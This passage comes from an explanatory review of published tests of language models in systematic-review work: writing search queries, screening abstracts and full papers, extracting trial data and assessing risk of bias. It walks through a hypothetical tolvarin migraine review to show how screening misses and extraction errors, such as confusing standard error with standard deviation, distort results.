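Even these results depend on choosing the best prompt after the test. With the four other prompts, o1 found between 43% and 54% in the first collection and between 26% and 42% in the second. Several models, including GPT-4, wrote queries that required a paper to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", which excludes most of the trials a reviewer wants.

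The repeat also explains why earlier results conflicted. The best ChatGPT prompt in 2023 found about 50% of relevant records in the first collection, whereas a replication by Staudinger and colleagues in 2024 found at most 15%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the gap to the replication's failure to check whether queries were valid, which meant that many malformed ones returned nothing. When the model could try again after a malformed query, the same kind of prompt found 51%. A model can also match human sensitivity if it starts from papers that the reviewers already know. The combined queries that GPT-3.5 built from several such papers found 74% of relevant records in the second collection, slightly more than the human queries did. However, the combined queries had an average precision of 0.02%, or very roughly 5,000 records to read for each relevant one, compared with about 29 for the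 human queries.

The highest figure for query writing comes from Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*. They had GPT-4o-mini work through the steps a librarian would follow. It identified the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, turned them into concepts, listed synonyms for each and assembled the query. Across 81 reviews, the queries found an average of 87% of the included studies. They found every included study in 62 reviews and none in three.

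The test was easier than a real search in two ways. Nasser and colleagues left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, which would rule out the tolvarin review, which had 13,000. They also had the model reconstruct each review's question from the finished review's title and abstract, which can name treatments the search found. When they started instead from ready-made descriptions of the population and treatment, average sensitivity was 62%, and the searches for 18 reviews returned nothing. They did not report precision.

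They also compare their 87% with 24% for LEADS, but the two numbers measure different things. Wang, Cao and colleagues limited the number of search results they counted to the number of studies in the original review, so for a review of 50 trials they counted only the first 50 results. By that strict measure, LEADS found about 25% of studies across more than 10,000 reviews, and GPT-4o found 6%. Running LEADS ten times and merging the results raised its figure above 70%.

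Tools that run the whole search themselves have done worse. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the paid version of Elicit on four reviews, choosing recent ones to avoid leakage. Elicit screens the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant to a question. Its average sensitivity was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches, but 41.8% of the papers it kept were eligible, compared with 7.55% of the records from the original searches.

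Across the four cases, the original reviews included 195 papers, and Elicit ended up with 70 of them. It retrieved and then rejected 34, one of them because it scored exactly 4.8 and the cutoff required more than 4.8. It never retrieved the other 91, even though 76 of those were in the index it searches. So the main problem was how Elicit ranked papers, which a bigger database alone would not fix. Elicit also found 11 eligible papers that the original searches had missed, and Lau and Golder suggest using it as a supplement. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports a separate test on four glaucoma reviews, in which Elicit found 26 of 106 included studies.

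General chatbots have a similar gap. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies as each of four cardiology reviews had included. Its lists overlapped with the reviews by only 42%, and it invented some references when asked for long lists on emerging topics. Web search was on, so ChatGPT could in principle have found and copied from the published reviews, which makes the low overlap more striking. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps before writing a report, could find the papers that experts cited in survey articles rather than medical reviews. The best of seven agents found 20.9% of them. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers.

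Some systems for review teams leave the final search query to a person. The system in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* suggests treatment and condition terms that the user can add to, edit or delete. The software in *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review* drafts three queries and lets the user choose and rewrite them. Its developers measured sensitivity on the broadest query, which raises the measured figure, but they searched only PubMed for studies that Cochrane teams had found in several databases, which lowers it.

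Another approach is to do without the query. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) took all 6,377 PubMed records from one month that matched the word "diabetes" and asked GPT-4o-mini which ones reported randomised trials. Two people who did not know the model's answers had identified 210. The model kept 1,080 records, including all 210 trials. Cochrane's standard search filter kept 2,197 and missed one trial, because its record contained "RCT" but no word beginning with "random". Finding all 210 trials supports a sensitivity above 95%, although the test covers only one disease and one month.

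Tran and colleagues call this a relatively simple task, since recognising a trial is easier than judging whether it fits a review's question. At about $0.0005 an abstract, the model could read all 179,000 records that PubMed added that month for only around $91. But if it wrongly kept 14% of them, as it did with the diabetes records, reviewers would have to remove some 24,000 false positives before considering the topic. Tran and colleagues therefore suggest running a broad keyword search for the disease first, then having the model read all the results.

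## Can a model exclude studies on its own?

When models judge whether a study fits a review's question, their results range from excellent to very poor. In a review of surgical mesh for preventing hernias, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept all 18 eligible studies and discarded 97% of the records. In a review of early symptoms of psychosis, the newer GPT-5 missed almost half of the eligible studies.

### Tests that went well

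Cao, Sang and colleagues (2025) refined screening prompts for GPT-4 on one part of their data and tested them on the rest. Across ten reviews and 48,425 records, mean sensitivity was 97.7% and mean specificity 85.2%. The sensitivity matches that of the human pairs in Gartlehner's trial, and the specificity is higher than their 68.7%. At those rates, GPT-4 would wrongly exclude about one of the tolvarin team's 50 eligible trials and leave about 1,470 ineligible records for the team to remove.

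In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) reran the searches from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. They first tested six models on 800 records, made up of every study the reviews had included and 23 rejected records from each review. GPT-3.5, with a prompt that heavily favoured inclusion, found every eligible study, while the best of three human researchers screening the same records found 77.5%. On all 119,691 records, the five models tested further found between 75.6% and 100% of eligible studies, but at most 9.6% of the records that a model kept were eligible.

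The team also combined screeners in pairs, keeping any record that either member wanted, and 66 combinations had perfect sensitivity. But GPT-3.5 with the lenient prompt found every eligible record alone, and adding a partner could not remove any. The best of the perfect pairs all included it, and ten different model partners gave the same precision, 45.8%, so the partners seem to have contributed nothing. About a third of the 800 records were eligible, so at that precision the pairs kept roughly 60% of the ineligible ones. In the tolvarin review, that would leave some 6,000 records to read. Sanghera and colleagues also picked each model's prompt using the same eligible studies on which they scored it. The reviews came out before most of the models did, so leakage into the training data may also have helped.

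The best recent result from a small group of reviews comes from *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026). The team used five reviews from their own department, two of them unfinished. For each review, the reviewers refined a prompt on five example papers, aiming to miss no relevant study even if that meant more reading. The team then ran three models on the other 10,819 records, about as many as the tolvarin search returned.

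| Model | Eligible studies found, of 181 | Sensitivity in the worst and best review | Ineligible records kept, of 10,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 179 | 90.5% and 100% | 645 |
| Llama 3.1 | 176 | 90.0% and 100% | 850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 148 | 76.7% and 88.9% | 229 |

Gemini's totals were better on both measures than those of the human pairs in Gartlehner's trial. But the test left out 545 records whose full papers the team could not obtain, and in two of the reviews one reviewer set the reference standard and a senior colleague checked it. Looareesuwan and colleagues still recommend using the models to support a second reviewer rather than to replace people.

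### Tests in which models lost much of the evidence

Both Cao's and Sanghera's teams used only Cochrane reviews. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, point out that Cochrane reviews made up only 3.5% of the reviews published between 2013 and 2022 and have unusually consistent methods. They tested their own screening program, OLIVER, on two non-Cochrane reviews. The first, on the use of phone and wearable device data in mental health, had 821 abstracts and 63 included studies. The second, on how many patients have a phase of early symptoms before psychosis, had 7,741 abstracts and 71 included studies. The table shows how many included studies each model found with the reviews' original criteria.

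| Model | First review, of 63 | Second review, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 57 |
| Gemini Flash | 62 | 15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku | 54 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 33 |

A team that chose Gemini Flash based on the first review would have lost 56 of 71 studies in the second. Pairing models did not solve the problem. In the second review, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano together found 31 of the 71 studies, even when one vote was enough to keep a record. Under the same rule, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast found 39, although GPT-5 mini alone had found 57. That should be possible only if GPT-5 mini gave different answers the second time.

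Godhwani and Benrimoh also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Selective automation would need these ratings to be reliable. In the second review, the average gap between the models' stated confidence and the share of decisions they got right was between 0.43 and 0.79, measured against the final list of studies. The paired models had a much smaller gap, about 0.15. But a small gap, like high accuracy, is easy to achieve when 99% of records are ineligible, and these pairs missed more than half of the included studies.

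Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked GPT-5 to rank abstracts instead of accepting or rejecting them. They gave it the eligibility criteria and one example of an included study for each of 25 Cochrane reviews, which had 144,120 abstracts in total. Reviewers who read only the top 15% would have missed 110 of the 535 papers that reported a study's main results (21%). To find all 535, they would have had to read 89% of the list. The 89% depends on a single badly ranked paper, so the 21% is more useful. Sung and colleagues could not explain the low rankings and concluded that people still need to read every abstract.

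A working review shows the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,888 records with two locally run models, and people settled the disagreements and low-confidence cases. The team also labelled 150 records by hand, of which 80 were relevant. Llama 3.3 found 54 of those (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout found 64 (80%). The paper does not report how many relevant records both models missed, which could be anywhere from none to 16. That number matters because people would not have checked records that both models confidently excluded.

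### Why a good average is little comfort

A mean sensitivity of 97.7% over ten reviews could come from nine reviews that lost no relevant studies and one that lost 23% of them. Cao's average of about 2% wrongly excluded and Clark's median of 28% can both be accurate summaries of different sets of reviews. A team is usually working on one review, so it needs to know whether the model would wrongly exclude few or many studies from that review.

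Nobody has found a good way to predict that. Sanghera and colleagues found only a weak link between how well people and models did on each review, with one explaining about 20% of the variation in the other's sensitivity. Godhwani and Benrimoh's second review was larger than the first, and its criteria did not follow the usual split into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. With only two reviews, it's impossible to say which difference mattered.

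A team could catch the worst failures by testing the model on eligible studies the team already knows. If the tolvarin team knows ten eligible trials, a model with the 52% sensitivity that GPT-5 had in the psychosis review has only about a 1.5% chance of finding nine or more. But a model with 90% sensitivity, which would miss five of the 50 trials, has a 35% chance of finding all ten. The trials a team already knows are also likely to be prominent ones with clear abstracts, so the true chance of false reassurance is probably higher.

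### Do newer models do better?

Published tests lag behind model releases. Looareesuwan's paper appeared in August 2026, but the newest model it tested dates from February 2025. The most recent models with published screening figures are in *TiAb Review Plugin*, a paper describing a free browser extension for screening. The extension's developers compared 16 configurations of two model families and chose Gemini 3.0 Flash with a prompt that favours sensitivity. On five public datasets of 1,038 to 5,628 records, the model found 94% to 100% of the eligible studies and excluded 49% to 88% of the records. Of the records it kept, 2% to 15% were eligible.

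They then tested nine more models on the dataset they had used for tuning, and none beat Gemini's 96.1% sensitivity. The comparison favours Gemini because they had chosen its settings using those same records. The latest models tended to keep fewer ineligible records but miss more eligible ones. A review team that switches to a newer model but keeps the same prompt may therefore lose studies that the old model kept.

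These results fit the small gains that Huotala and colleagues found in software engineering, though the 100% sensitivity they cite from Qiu's health technology reviews shows that some current systems can do better. So far, the newest results on medical reviews vary less than those from OLIVER's two reviews. Their lowest sensitivity is 94%, while OLIVER's results fell as low as 21% with a comparable Gemini Flash model. Five public datasets are too few to show that sensitivity will stay at or above 94%.

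### Language models against older classifiers

Harasgama found no direct comparison of language models with trained classifiers, but some have appeared since. In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (2026), Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on 70% of the records in each of six medical reviews. They then tested the classifiers and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that received only the eligibility criteria, on the other 30%.

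On average, Llama was about as sensitive as a single human screener but kept more ineligible records. Three classifiers were slightly less sensitive than a person and kept fewer ineligible records. The fourth, naïve Bayes, was highly sensitive mainly because it kept most records. The classifiers' results also depended heavily on the review. In three reviews, at least one program matched a single human on both measures, but none did in the other three, which were all reviews of drug classes.

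To train a classifier this way, the tolvarin team would first have to screen 7,000 of its 10,000 records by hand. Aigner and colleagues think this makes sense mostly for regularly updated reviews, where earlier decisions provide the labels, and only while the question stays the same.

Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026), in *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract*, tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on 10,793 new records for a database of physiotherapy trials. Even with 4,000 labelled examples, the two tools missed about one relevant trial in eight. Classifiers the team trained itself had higher accuracy and precision. Copilot's sensitivity was 70% at first and rose to about ChatGPT's level when the team repeated the test two months later. The two human screeners agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the tools' apparent mistakes may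 be matters of opinion.

A third option is to train a language model further on a review's own decisions. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) did this with a very small model in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. Among 8,277 records, the model found 91.2% of the relevant ones and excluded 86.4% of the others. It also gave the same answers every time. But the training and test records came from one review, and the tolvarin team would still miss four trials at a sensitivity of 91.2%.

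Active learning, in which the program keeps learning as reviewers label records, also missed studies. Sung and colleagues ran ASReview, a free active-learning tool, on ten of their Cochrane reviews and stopped after 500 records in each. By then it had found 373 of the 419 included papers. Some of the reviews were so large that 500 records was very early to stop, and the tool might have found the other 46 papers soon afterwards.

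### How a model comes to exclude an eligible study

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines why models and people disagree. People and at least two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, separately screened just over 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. The team sorted 108 disagreements by cause. In 45 of them a model had wrongly excluded a paper, and the table groups those cases.

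| Cause | Wrong exclusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudged the topic or misapplied a criterion | 14 | It took a paper on using AI to write software tests for a paper on testing AI |
| The model read a term more narrowly than the reviewers | 12 | It did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry |
| The abstract left out the deciding fact | 10 | An abstract on estimating effort did not mention expert judgment |
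| The topic was not the paper's main focus | 5 | A paper covered testing alongside code generation and bug fixing |
| The model combined the criteria wrongly | 4 | It required two criteria when either one was enough |

Missing abstracts can also cause problems. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 records without abstracts, 6.7% of their total, before testing. Aigner and colleagues filled in missing abstracts from PubMed where they could, but an average of 5.8% of the records in each review still had none. Some records had a list of authors in place of the abstract, and others had text that broke off partway. Aigner's team also removed the records without abstracts, so we can infer little from the published sensitivities about records with only a title. The tolvarin search might contain 600 of them. A cautious reviewer would keep a promising title and look up the paper, but a model will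 do so reliably only if the prompt tells it to.

Even a complete abstract often omits something that the criteria require. The tolvarin protocol requires at least twelve weeks of treatment, and many abstracts won't give the duration. The model's response to missing information depends on its instructions. Looareesuwan and colleagues told their models to assume that missing information might be in the full paper, and to exclude a record only if the abstract clearly contradicted a criterion. OLIVER's prompt instructed models to include an abstract only if it met every inclusion criterion. That difference probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, although the reviews and most of the models also differed. OLIVER's psychosis review required studies to report how common the early phase was, a detail that an abstract may leave out. The human screeners sent 659 papers to the next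 stage and eventually kept 71, while GPT-5 would have sent only 225 to the next stage.

Models make a different kind of mistake with populations on the edge of a criterion, where the facts are present but the model draws the wrong conclusion. Most of Gemini's errors in Looareesuwan's study were of this kind. It excluded studies of people over 40 or over 70 from reviews of adults. It also failed to infer that patients taking osteoporosis drugs had osteoporosis, and missed studies that qualified because at least half of their patients met the criterion. The tolvarin trial in people aged 16 to 65 is harder still, because only the full paper reports separate results for adults.

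Reviewers also share definitions they never write down. In a review of women in open-source software, the models excluded papers on why people leave projects because the abstracts didn't use the word "participation" or "contribution". The human reviewers saw the connection immediately. Mäntylä and colleagues advise teams to define their key terms and list near misses before they start. For tolvarin, a team might state that a trial with some participants under 18 is eligible if it reports adults separately, and that an abstract with a mixed age range should go forward.

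Models can also misapply the logic of the criteria. Qwen 2.5 sometimes treated a list headed "any of the following" as if a study had to meet every item. Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble with an exclusion criterion that contained the word "not", and often gave the right reason followed by the wrong decision. GPT-4.1 mini handled the same criterion correctly. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest asking the model about each criterion separately and combining the answers with an ordinary program, but they note that nobody has yet measured how much any of their suggestions help.

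Better prompt wording can recover many missed studies, but it usually leaves reviewers more records to read. Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the psychosis criteria by population, comparison, outcome and type of study, and nudged the models towards inclusion. Grok 4 Fast then found 60 of the 71 studies instead of 31, but also kept 1,896 ineligible records instead of 159. The researchers knew the new wording was better only because they already had the list of included studies, which a team in the middle of its first screening does not have.

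### Full papers

Results are no more consistent for full papers, although these should be easier to judge because they contain facts missing from abstracts. *TiAb Review Plugin* cites a test on six thoracic surgery reviews in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. In another test, on 170 papers from one review, ChatGPT 5.0 had the same sensitivity but a specificity of 70%. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* reports a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 47.4% for Review Copilot, a program built on GPT-4, across four published reviews.

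If a model screened the 400 full papers in the tolvarin review at the thoracic surgery rates, it would wrongly exclude six or seven eligible trials and keep 14 ineligible papers. At Review Copilot's rates, it would wrongly exclude about one eligible trial, but the team would still have to reject 184 of the 350 ineligible papers.

Looareesuwan and colleagues reversed their rule for full papers and told the models to exclude a paper if any criterion was missing or unclear. Llama 3.1 found 93% to 100% of the eligible studies in each review, Gemini 2.0 Flash 83% to 100%, and Qwen 2.5 67% to 90%. Gemini's answers also changed between runs with the same prompt and papers. In a review of cholesterol drugs, it found 25 of the 30 eligible studies in its worst run and 27 in its best.

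These figures also leave out the losses from the first stage. To test the two stages separately, the researchers put studies that a model had wrongly excluded on their abstracts back in with the full papers. In a real review without human checks, those studies would be lost. If a model had 95% sensitivity at each stage, and its mistakes at the two stages were unrelated, the tolvarin team would finish with about 45 of its 50 trials.

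### The model as an extra reviewer

A model can't exclude a study by itself if people still screen everything and the model only adds another opinion. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tried this on full papers in three areas of orthopaedics. Two people and GPT-5 each judged the same 251 papers, and a senior reviewer settled every disagreement.

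GPT-5 found 37 of the 39 eligible studies and wrongly included one other. The two human reviewers disagreed on seven papers, and GPT-5 gave the same answer as the senior reviewer on all seven. It also contradicted both reviewers on another seven papers where they had agreed. The reviewers were wrong on four of these, having included three ineligible studies and missed an eligible one, and GPT-5 was wrong on the other three. It rejected one of those three for not reporting infections five years after surgery, when the paper did report them. The most expensive of the three runs cost $3.29 and took 58 minutes.

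That is a good result for seven extra decisions by a senior reviewer, but the accuracy figures are probably too high. The team assumed the people and GPT-5 were right whenever they agreed. GPT-5 had also selected the papers by screening 4,353 abstracts, so any eligible study it missed at that stage was left out of the accuracy figures. With only nine to 15 eligible studies per topic, the lower limits of the 95% intervals for sensitivity are 66% to 68%.

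Extra opinions also help with abstracts. In Mäntylä's six reviews, the models found four relevant papers that people had overlooked. Both models kept one that both human screeners had missed, a study of time pressure in a software team, which was the exact subject of the review.

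## Can a model extract data and judge study quality on its own?

Once the tolvarin team has its 50 eligible trials, it needs perhaps 20 values from each. If a model extracted all 1,000 values alone, at the median error rate of 14% in Clark's review, about 140 would be wrong. Models do worst on outcome figures and on items where a reviewer has to decide what counts as an answer, so errors would be more common there.

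### Facts, outcome figures and interpretation

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, broke their results down by type of data. They extracted data by hand from 58 trials behind six published meta-analyses, reviews that pool numerical results. In April 2025 they gave the same papers to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini. They measured precision, the share of returned values that were right, and recall, the share of required values that the model found. A model that leaves every hard field blank can have high precision but poor recall.

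With a generic prompt, the models found only 21–45% of the statistical results, such as group means and standard deviations. Prompts that named the outcomes each review needed raised this to 38–76%. Telling a model to check its own answer added less than two percentage points to recall on average.

Li and colleagues then sorted the data into three tiers by how hard each type is to extract and how much damage a mistake does. The table shows their targets for each tier and the three models' results with the tailored prompts.

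| Tier | Type of data | Target recall | Recall achieved | Target precision | Precision achieved | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study details, such as location, participants and eligibility criteria | 80% | 76% to 84% | 90% | 75% to 89% | Look at values the model marks as doubtful |
| 2 | Items for judging quality, such as blinding | 85% | 73% to 78% | 95% | 86% to 95% | Interpret vague or unclear reporting |
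| 3 | Statistical results | 90% | 38% to 76% | 95% | 81% to 95% | Verify the figures, including the comparison group and the direction of the effect |

None of the ten combinations of model and method reached both targets in any tier, including the first, which the paper describes as achievable now. The case for accepting first-tier data without routine checks therefore depends on errors there doing little harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a trial's location, but less so for participants' characteristics, which can determine whether a trial belongs in a subgroup analysis.

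Zabaleta and Lin found a steeper decline in their SciLitBench tests. They had 22 models extract six items from each of 888 papers on automating reviews. The best model gave the right publication year 97% of the time. For items with several correct labels, they measured overlap by dividing the number of labels that the model and the researchers shared by the number of different labels that either gave. If the researchers label a paper's approach "neural network" and "rules", and a model answers "neural network" and "regression", the overlap is one third. The best average overlap was 0.70 for a paper's field, 0.61 for the review stage being automated and 0.37 for the technical approach.

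The last two items, each paper's evaluation findings and limitations, were open-ended. No model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation findings or 25% of the limitations that the researchers had recorded. Only models that returned very little had high precision. Llama 3 70B, for example, had 92% precision on evaluation findings but only about 1% recall.

Zabaleta and Lin also ran Llama 3.3 70B through the stages in sequence on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the abstract stage, but of the 33 papers that reached extraction, only four were correct on every item. This is partly because small error rates add up over many items. If a model is right on 95% of items and its errors are unrelated, it will get all 20 values right for only 36% of trials.

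These results come from one review, which used categories the researchers devised themselves. A trial's sample size is much less open to interpretation than a paper's limitations, so a model would probably do better on the tolvarin form. The strongest commercial models may also do better. The contrast with screening is still informative because both results come from the same model and the same review.

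### Very accurate, but incomplete

The best large-scale figures come from *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which describes a two-year testing programme that compared 51,352 extracted data points with completed human reviews. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 100% (median 100%), and completeness from 85% to 98% (median 92%). At the median rates, 80 of the tolvarin team's 1,000 values would be missing, and the other 920 would contain almost no errors.

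Extraction was less complete for studies with several subgroups, papers dense with data and findings that were not statistically significant. If the model leaves out outcomes on which tolvarin made no difference, the remaining data will make the drug look better than it is. Experts also supervised the AI systems throughout the programme, so these are not error rates for a model working alone. The researchers recommend the systems as a strong aid to experts but not yet as independent agents.

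Another system had the opposite weakness, leaving fewer than one in ten required fields blank but filling in many incorrectly. Its developers built it on GPT-4o, gave the model a definition of every field, and used trials from a review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. On five trials from an update of the review, GPT-4o got 69% of the text items and 60% of the numbers right. OpenAI's later model o3, with the same prompts, got 82% and 74%.

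Two features of that test worked against the models. Reviewers accepted text answers with the right meaning, but numbers had to match exactly. Some reference values had also been requested directly from the trials' authors, so no model could have found them in the papers. Even so, an error rate of one number in four is too high for data that go straight into a pooled result.

A detailed prompt may therefore lead a model to fill gaps with wrong numbers, which are harder for a reviewer to notice. That did not happen much in Li's test, where tailored prompts raised average recall by about 15 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 extracted trial characteristics with 82% accuracy, and Claude extracted yes-or-no outcomes, such as how many patients recovered, with about 70% to 75% accuracy.

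### How extraction goes wrong

Across all experiments, Li and colleagues counted about 22,000 errors. Missing values made up 87.8% of them, wrong values 10.3%, overly vague answers 1.2% and wrong units 0.7%. These counts include errors from the weaker prompts and models, so a good setup would have fewer omissions. The table gives examples of common mistakes from the tolvarin review.

| Mistake | What the paper reports | What the model returns |
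|---|---|---|
| Wrong trial arm | 104 patients on tolvarin and 108 on placebo | 108 patients on tolvarin |
| Wrong time point | Migraine days at week 12, which the protocol specifies, and at week 24 | The week 24 result |
| Wrong statistic | A mean of 6.1 days with a standard error of 0.28 | A mean of 6.1 days with a standard deviation of 0.28 |
| Omitted subgroup | Results for all patients, with adults in a separate table | Only the result for all patients |
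| Invented value | No standard deviation | A standard deviation of 2.8 |

Models made similar mistakes in Li's test. One gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17. Another answer gave the share of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the treatment group (5%). Both wrong figures look plausible on a form. A model also shortened "1:1 computer-generated list" to "randomized", which is true but leaves out detail that reviewers need to judge the risk of bias.

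In the insomnia project, a change in prompting led GPT-4o to enter many more values that should not have been there. When it extracted everything in one pass, it filled in about 30% of the fields that the human extractors had left empty. The developers then asked about four fields at a time, and asked again about any field where the model had found nothing. The share rose to 97%. Some of those entries may have been real figures that the review did not need, but they were still wrong for its purposes.

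The same persistent method was more accurate than the single pass (96.3% vs. 84.4%) on ten psoriasis trials in which few values were missing. A team that tests prompts only on well-reported trials could therefore easily choose the one most likely to invent data.

### A standard error in the wrong column

A standard deviation describes how much patients differ from one another. The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in a group of 100 it is a tenth as large. Papers often print either one after a mean and a "±", and a footnote may be the only way to tell which it is.

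In the earlier example, confusing the two gave one trial far too much weight. When trials measure an outcome on different scales, the mistake also distorts the effect itself, because reviewers divide each trial's difference between groups by the standard deviation to put all the trials on a common scale. By a common rule of thumb, a standardised mean difference, as the result is called, is small at 0.2 and large at 0.8.

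The tolvarin trial that found a benefit of 0.4 migraine days had 100 patients in each group and a standard deviation of about 2.83 days, so the standard error of each group's average is 0.283.

- Correct: 0.4 / 2.83 = 0.14
- With the standard error in place of the standard deviation: 0.4 / 0.283 = 1.41

The mistake has turned a negligible effect into a very large one. In general, it multiplies the effect by the square root of the group size, so the distortion is greater in bigger trials.

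Pooling doesn't remove the problem. With 100 patients per group, the variance of a standardised difference *d* is roughly 0.02 + *d*²/400, so the mistake lowers the trial's weight only from 50 to 40. Suppose the other trial, with a benefit of 1.2 days and a standard error of 0.3, also had 100 patients per group. Its standardised effect is then 0.57, and the mistake raises the pooled effect from 0.35 to 0.95.

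Li's error counts do not separate this mistake from other wrong values, so its rate cannot be calculated from them. But even the highest precision on statistical results in that test, 95%, means that one in 20 of the figures the model returned was wrong, and a single error of this kind can change a review's conclusion.

### What a risk-of-bias tool asks

To assess a trial's risk of bias, an assessor first extracts details of how the trial was run, then makes a judgement. With Cochrane's first tool, from 2011, assessors rated each kind of bias directly. Its 2019 replacement, RoB 2, splits the work into smaller questions.

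RoB 2 has 22 signalling questions, which are factual or near-factual questions about the trial, grouped into five areas of bias, or domains (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025, *ROBOTO2*). Assessors answer each one with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. A flowchart converts the answers into a rating for each domain: low risk, some concerns or high risk. The five domain ratings are then combined into an overall rating, which can be low only if all five are low. The rating applies to one result, so the same trial could be at low risk of bias for migraine days and high risk for side effects.

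Suppose a tolvarin trial randomised 212 patients and has final data for 180. To rate the missing-data domain, an assessor first checks whether data were available for all, or nearly all, of the patients. They were not, so the assessor looks for evidence that the gaps did not bias the result, such as an analysis that gives the same answer under different assumptions. The paper has none. Patients' migraines could have affected whether they dropped out, because people who are not improving often leave. The assessor must then judge whether this is likely to have happened. Far more people left the tolvarin group than the placebo group, so the assessor answers "probably yes", and the flowchart gives a rating of high risk.

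Suppose a model takes 180 as the number randomised. The data then seem complete, so the answer to the opening question becomes yes and the flowchart stops at low risk. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misidentified how many people had entered or finished a trial, miscalculated the share with complete data, and then got later questions in the same domain wrong.

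Other errors came after the model had found the right passage. One paper reported that a psychologist made the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function. Claude quoted this but answered "no information" on how the investigators generated the sequence.

### How well models use it

Huang's team tested Claude on 40 trials that three trained reviewers had also assessed. The model's answers matched the reviewers' on 83.2% of the signalling questions. Its overall ratings matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of cases when the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% when it was the effect of adhering to it. An assessment took the model 1.9 minutes and a person 31.5 minutes.

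Even those rates are less impressive than they look. Cochrane and the reviewers both rated all 20 trials in the second group as high risk overall, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored 100%. In the first group, always answering "some concerns" would have matched Cochrane on 12 of 20 trials (60%).

In Huang's test, Claude's ratings did not always follow from its own answers to the signalling questions. The biggest improvement came when the researchers ran those answers through the official flowcharts instead of letting Claude choose the ratings. Agreement with the reviewers rose from 55% to 95% for one domain and from 70% to 90% for the overall rating in the second group, though most other domains changed little. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers, domain ratings and overall rating are consistent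 with each other and with the evidence.

The ROBOTO2 system also leaves the flowcharts to ordinary software. Chintalapati and colleagues tested four models on the signalling questions for 245 pediatric trials that experts had assessed by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it received the full paper, scoring 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The models were often too cautious, choosing "no information" or an answer pointing to high risk when the paper contained reassuring evidence.

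Claude 2 erred in the other direction. In Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, the model rated 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews and agreed with the Cochrane authors' overall rating on 41%. In 16 of the 18 most serious disagreements over individual domains, Claude rated the risk low and the Cochrane authors rated it high. The researchers did not name RoB 2 in their main prompt, to make the model less likely to recall published ratings from its training.

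Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who each call 80% of trials low risk at random will agree 68% of the time. Researchers therefore report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Claude 2's kappa for the overall rating was 0.22.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues also ran every assessment three times, which gives some evidence on whether a team could accept Claude's consistent ratings and send the others to people. Claude gave the same ratings in all three runs for 68 trials and varied on 32. Its agreement with the Cochrane authors was about the same in both groups, so consistency did not indicate whether a rating was right.

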